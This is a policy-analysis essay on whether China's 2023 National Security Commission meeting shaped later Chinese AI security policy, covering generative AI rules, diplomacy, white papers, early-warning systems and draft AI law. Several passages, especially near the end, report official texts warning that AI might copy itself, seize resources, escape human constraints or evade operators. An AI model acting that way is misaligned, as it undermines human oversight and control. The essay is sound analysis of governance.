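Bishop also looked at the meeting as a whole, but he saw more change. "Everything in Xi's PRC is national security," he wrote, and the system was hardening against foreign and domestic threats. He thought leaders were trying to coordinate security and development better, with security apparently "winning out" over the economy. CNN quoted this remark and described a concept of security that had spread from politics and defence to the deep sea, the polar regions and AI. On this view, the readout mentioned AI because the concept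 of security had expanded to cover almost every field by 2023.

The wording is strong evidence that the AI line continued existing policy. The Politburo had used nearly the same phrase in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Readers who came to the readout from that morning's news about AI and extinction had good reason to be surprised by the line, unless they knew of the 2021 announcement.

Continuity explains less well why AI rose to second among the five tasks. Greitens's best evidence that Xi's language guides policy is that early warning and public education went from the 2022 congress report into documents the Commission adopted. AI did not follow that path, and its rise probably had more to do with the spread of generative AI than with habit.

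Bishop's point about security and the economy is also harder to apply to AI than to consulting firms. Police raids on foreign companies had a visible economic cost, while the AI line had none by itself. A month earlier, the Politburo had called for AI development and innovation before it mentioned risk. Even if security was taking priority over the economy in general, AI was one of the fields where this was not yet settled.

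### AI as something to use

Shen Yi, a Fudan University professor, was the only Chinese expert whom the Global Times quoted directly after the AI line. He expected China to embrace such technologies and mentioned only their benefits, saying they would "unleash productive forces" and serve governance and national security.

Shen's optimism is a strange answer to a call for better governance. The newspaper may have asked him a broader question or cut a longer reply. His optimism may also partly reflect the audience. The English-language Global Times is written largely for foreigners, and the same article emphasizes visits to China by the heads of Tesla, JPMorgan and the chipmaker Nvidia. An article that presents China as open for business would be a poor place to announce new restrictions on technology.

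The readout twice calls for using technology to strengthen security work, and Xi had wanted AI used in policing and government since 2018. Creemers regards AI as critical to Beijing's plans for a new growth model, in which older industries upgrade instead of shrinking. Arcesati finds the same hopes in remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who expected AI to bring about "a new industrial revolution". She describes security and development in these texts as aims that reinforce each other but also compete.

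This reading explains the AI line least well of the four, because the line doesn't mention use, growth or innovation. But it helps rule out another interpretation, since officials who expected AI to raise productivity and help the police were unlikely to read "security governance" as an instruction to slow the technology down. They would more likely have looked for rules that made AI dependable enough to use widely.

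A seminar in Beijing on the day after the meeting gives some idea of how specialists combined these concerns. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) hosted the event and published an account of it, *The 66th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023). The seminar covered the security challenges and governance of generative AI. Speakers came from the technology companies Baidu and iFlytek and from several universities. Discussants included researchers from two military universities, a state-owned defence electronics group and CICIR, the think-tank where Li Wei worked. Zhu Qichao, of the National University of Defense Technology, moderated.

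The participants thought that growing autonomy in AI was bringing more "uncertainties and insecurities", and they saw technological development and national security as closely linked. In response, they proposed that government and the market cooperate on computing power and on building up the AI industry, along with guidance for the "sound development" of the technology. The short summary includes both worry about what AI might do and eagerness to have more of it, and does not present the two as conflicting.

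The account does not mention the Commission. A seminar with speakers from so many institutions must have been arranged before the readout came out, so it cannot count as a response to the AI line. For that reason, it is useful evidence of what "AI security" already meant to people close to the military and the security ministry before the new party phrase appeared. They were discussing greater autonomy, which goes beyond content control, but the summary contains no scenario in which people lose control of a system. Three years later, CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) announced a more specific discussion in the same series, on "Frontier AI Risks and Governance" and the room for cooperation with the United States.

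## What the party did about AI security after the meeting

The first new AI policy came six weeks after the Commission met. By late 2026, party leaders and regulators had issued enough texts to test the competing interpretations of the Commission's line on AI. Few of these texts legally bind companies. Most are speeches, plans and official essays that show priorities.

### The generative AI rules of July 2023

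On 13 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies published the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the final version of rules that the Administration had released in draft in April. According to the order issued with the measures, the Administration had approved them at an internal meeting on 23 May, a week before the Commission met. The Commission could have influenced late changes or the decision to publish, but it is unlikely to have shaped the main content.

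The Measures took effect on 15 August and were milder than the draft. Providers had to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable, but no longer had to guarantee that it was true and accurate. The Measures dropped the three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, though providers still had to correct the model and report the problem. The rules did not cover companies that developed or used generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

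The security assessment requirement still applied, but only to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", whose providers also had to register their algorithms. The requirement depends on how much a service might influence the public, regardless of what its model can do. A modest public chatbot may therefore need an assessment, while a far more capable model used only inside a company does not. An official worried about losing control of AI would probably want to examine the more capable model first.

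The Measures are therefore the best evidence for the political-control reading, and they have clearer legal force than almost anything that followed. But they also have ordinary purposes, such as preventing discrimination and protecting personal data. The labels that the regulator has required on AI-generated content since September 2025 can likewise help against fraud as well as political rumours.

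### "Human control" in diplomacy

On 18 July 2023, five days after the rules came out, Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun raised a different danger at the UN Security Council. He said the world had to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He called for risk warning and response mechanisms, and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, a US research group that campaigns for international limits on superhuman AI, quotes the speech in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo collects encouraging statements, so it is a poor guide to how often Chinese officials talk this way.

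In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan notes that the top leadership was now endorsing language from the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a summit in Britain. Sheehan is cautious about that signature because the declaration imposed no new requirements and Beijing had long feared being excluded from international rule-making. A year later Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This commitment was more specific, but it concerned military command.

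None of this created a duty for Chinese AI companies. China's binding AI rules in 2023 were mostly about content, and language about human control of AI appeared mainly in statements for foreigners. The leadership may have seen loss of control as a useful diplomatic subject, or diplomats may have been able to raise a danger that regulators did not yet have the tools to address.

### AI beside disasters and accidents

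The party brought the language of safety into domestic policy in July 2024, at the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that sets the direction of economic and social policy for years ahead. It promised, in the official English version of its decision, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

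"Supervision and regulation" translates *jianguan* (监管), a narrower term than "governance", which the Commission's drafters had chosen instead. The verb also changed, from raising the level of something that already existed in 2023 to establishing a system in 2024. The decision did not name a responsible agency or set a deadline, and Sheehan reported that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI.

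The clause appears under public security, beside disasters and biosecurity. Sheehan is confident that it does not refer to politically unwelcome content, because the decision deals with that briefly in another section. Official explanations differed on which dangers it does cover. One mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations". A People's Daily article came closer to frontier AI risk, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

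In February 2025 the party and the State Council published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security among the risks it covers, along with others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan gives duties to officials rather than to developers. Because emergency planning assumes that prevention can fail, the plan brought AI closer to the worst-case preparation that the May 2023 meeting had demanded of the whole security apparatus.

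The Politburo used a similar grouping on 28 February, at a study session on the Peaceful China Initiative, the party's programme for public order and safety. Xi again put political security first and defined it as the security of the regime, the system and ideology. In a separate sentence, he asked for more work on disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, cybersecurity and AI security, and for a shift towards preventing harm. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* includes the Chinese and English texts.

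Xi had just dealt with political and ideological security when he placed AI in a different list, which counts against reading "AI security" as mainly a term for protecting party rule. The placement doesn't show that the Politburo was thinking about runaway AI, because a faulty hospital system, a pile-up caused by a self-driving car or a wave of AI-assisted fraud would also fit beside food poisoning and factory fires. The public-security texts of 2024 and 2025 show concern about large-scale physical and social harm, which overlaps only partly with frontier AI risk.

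### The white paper on national security

On 12 May 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"). It lists 20 fields of security, with AI and data at the end. A later passage is headed 筑牢网络、数据、人工智能安全屏障, "build solid security barriers for networks, data and AI". The heading has the same fields in the same order as the Commission's AI line, but separates them with Chinese list commas. The passage then deals with each in turn, which supports the view that the Commission also meant three fields.

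All five of the Commission's tasks from the readout also reappear in the white paper, as does the slogan about the two patterns. The last chapter repeats the Commission's four priorities for modernising the security system and uses *shizhan shiyong* in a heading about security capabilities. The section under that heading starts with settling local disputes, organising social work and securing supplies of energy, minerals and grain. Defence comes later, which is further evidence against translating the phrase as "actual combat".

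But the sentence on AI has other origins. It promises a "supervision and assessment system" for AI security and a protection system covering people, technology, equipment and management. Both phrases appear almost word for word in the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017. The principle of giving equal weight to development and security, and combining innovation with governance by law, comes from the July 2023 rules on generative AI. These two documents could have supplied the whole sentence without the Commission's readout.

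The white paper describes policy and places no duties on companies. Its passage on AI names no frontier danger, but an earlier chapter groups AI with quantum technology and biotechnology as sources of risks that are hard to foresee and might even reshape global security. But the paper also warns that a lack of development is the greatest insecurity. Sheehan calls this a long-standing party phrase and thinks it keeps the goal of catching up with the United States near the top of the agenda.

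### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

The most suggestive link between the Commission's meeting and later AI policy is the language of early warning. In 2023 this language referred to a system for national security as a whole, and two years later Xi used similar words about AI.

| Date | Source | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan | Monitoring and early-warning mechanism | AI security |
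| May 2023 | Commission readout | Risk monitoring and early-warning system | National security |
| July 2023 | Ambassador at the UN | Risk warning and response mechanisms | AI |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Technology monitoring, early warning for risks, emergency response | AI |
| May 2025 | White paper | Risk monitoring and early-warning system; separate emergency management system | National security |
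| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Laws and regulations, technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | AI |

The April 2025 study session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. Xinhua's official account, translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about chips, basic software, data, talent and industrial uses. Near the end, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He wanted officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical standards, to build systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He did not specify the risks or say which agency would run the systems.

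Compared with Xinhua's readout of the 2023 meeting, the April wording calls for officials to monitor a technology instead of risks in general, and it replaces the vague "combination punches" with emergency response. Emergency response is closer to extreme-scenario thinking as Chinese writers had explained it. But Xi did not use the term "extreme-scenario thinking" at the April session, and the white paper's passage on preventing risk mentions only bottom-line thinking.

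Officials could also have found this vocabulary elsewhere. The State Council called for an early-warning mechanism for AI in 2017. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency handling, and the white paper lists the same elements among the mechanisms created under the 2021 Data Security Law. A lawyer or engineer extending existing digital rules to AI would have arrived at much the same words without the Commission.

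According to the white paper, the general system for monitoring and warning, which covers all fields and operates at several levels, had "begun to take shape" by May 2025. The government still wanted to invest in its infrastructure, develop indicators and standards, and survey risks. The system should include AI, which is one of the 20 fields the white paper lists, but what it would measure there is unknown. Counting viral deepfakes and testing whether models can evade their operators would both qualify as AI risk monitoring, but they would serve very different purposes.

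### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Technical officials were more specific than party leaders about extreme dangers. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee published a voluntary AI safety governance framework. It discusses the use of AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility of a future system acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. Neither the Commission's readout nor the Politburo texts of 2025 mention any such danger.

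At a Politburo study session in January 2026, Xi "sounded the alarm" about loss of control, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists. The subject was future technologies in general, so the remark is only indirect evidence of his view of AI.

He applied the idea directly to AI on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that the faster the technology advanced, the more promptly governments had to improve their measures to prevent loss of control (失控, *shikong*), and he called for keeping AI "always under human control". Arcesati considers this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. *Shikong* is less open to broad interpretation than the party's older term, "controllable", and she thinks it is best understood as the risk of AI systems going wrong.

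Arcesati still isn't sure that the leadership shares many AI safety researchers' fear that very capable systems will pursue goals their makers never intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may refer to flaws in the models themselves. But a party journal essay published the day before the speech described human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi now gave it a prominent place, as he had at a science conference a few days earlier.

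Lu attributes the change to Chinese models having come close to the frontier. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications instead. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, since Beijing also needs to engage with other countries' fears if it wants to lead the world on AI governance. If Lu is right about the cause, the change has little to do with the 2023 meeting, which took place when Chinese companies were still hurrying to build their first competitors to ChatGPT.

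State media gave the speech a rather mild interpretation. Two days later, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) explained Xi's description of AI as a "trusted tool" with examples of biased algorithms, people trapped in information bubbles, and the misuse of data. The commentary mentioned the danger of technology escaping control and harming human welfare, but it didn't describe how that might happen. It also said the aim was not to shackle AI, which Xi had compared to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

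*Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, was much more direct in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", 2026), Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The argument closely resembles the one Gao Wen and his co-authors made in a 2021 scientific paper, about five years before it appeared in *Qiushi*.

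The essay lists this threat to human survival after fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and weapons that shorten the time for military decisions. Qing calls it "even more alarming" than the others. The essay later repeats Xi's July wording on laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, so a reader can connect the early-warning systems with the threat to human survival. No earlier leadership text had made that connection so clearly.

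An essay in *Qiushi* carries authority but is not an order, and this one is about international negotiations. Qing uses the dangers of AI to argue for the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, and against American export controls. Qing also condemns countries that overextend the concept of national security in AI, although China's own doctrine lists AI as a security field. The white paper had already denied that China's broad idea of security was an overextension. These political uses are a reason for caution, but Qing could have made the same case by citing deepfakes and attacks on power grids, without warning of human extinction.

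### Laws still in preparation

Legislation came more slowly. In early June 2023 the State Council published a legislative plan that included a draft AI law. The 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. In its article on AI, the state promises to support research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Xinhua described this as bringing AI into the legal system for cybersecurity. The law's AI article does not itself require developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

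The party kept AI on the security agenda in its planning documents. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, the Central Committee called for stronger national security capabilities in emerging fields, listing networks, data and AI first. The Commission's grouping of these three had become standard by then.

On 31 July 2026, two weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the government's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The NDRC made a similar promise on 3 November. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

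At the November briefing, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the government would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under lighter rules. A disclosure requirement that covered models before release would be an important change from 2023, when the rules applied only to services for the public. Its value for frontier AI risk would depend on what counts as an incident.

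According to Sina's report of the briefing, Wang mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said a Chinese model had helped respond to one of them. Wang wanted countries to work together on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to them. Chinese and American leaders had agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to iFeng. The language of warning and response was now part of diplomacy with the United States, the rival that many foreign readers had thought the worst-case sentence was about.

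Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection after the July speech, expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed support for open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall these models after releasing them, so a government that mainly feared losing control would have reason to restrict them. Xi's support suggests that in mid-2026 growth and influence abroad still outweighed that fear.

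### Whether the meeting caused the later policy

No second meeting of the Commission's current term appears to have been publicly reported by late 2026. The Commission usually doesn't publicize its meetings, so it may well have met several times and discussed AI. The September 2026 conference at which officials conveyed Xi's instruction on public order was not a Commission meeting. China Daily's account is about crime, fraud and local disputes, and includes a familiar request to use technology in security work.

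The official accounts of the two study sessions in 2025 do not mention the May 2023 meeting either, nor does the *Qiushi* essay, which cites Xi's Shanghai speech as its authority. The white paper mentions the Commission's first meeting, in April 2014, because Xi announced his security doctrine there, but it does not mention the 2023 meeting. These omissions are weak evidence against influence, since the documents adopted in 2023 are unpublished and drafters of public texts normally cite leaders' speeches and party congresses. But without such references, the only evidence for a direct effect is timing and similar wording.

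The meeting came too late to have had much effect on the generative AI rules. Timing also weakens the case that it led to the draft AI law, since the State Council published its legislative plan about a week after the Commission met and must have prepared most of it earlier. Similar wording is stronger evidence that the meeting influenced the white paper as a whole, which follows the Commission's agenda closely. But older documents, from the 2017 plan to the Politburo's November 2021 announcement, explain the paper's wording on AI at least as well.

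Other developments could have produced the later policies without the meeting. Prominent Chinese scientists kept issuing warnings after 2023, Chinese models became much more powerful, and in 2026 officials could point to real incidents. These developments explain the growing concern about loss of control better than the meeting's short instruction, which never mentioned it.

The Commission may still have influenced the bureaucracy. Xi's endorsement of a task gives an agency a reason to ask for staff, money or a larger role. An official who wanted AI in the 2025 emergency plan, for example, could have pointed to the 2023 list. Such influence would leave almost no public trace. It is most likely to have affected the early-warning system, because the Commission adopted a document on it and the government later reported progress.
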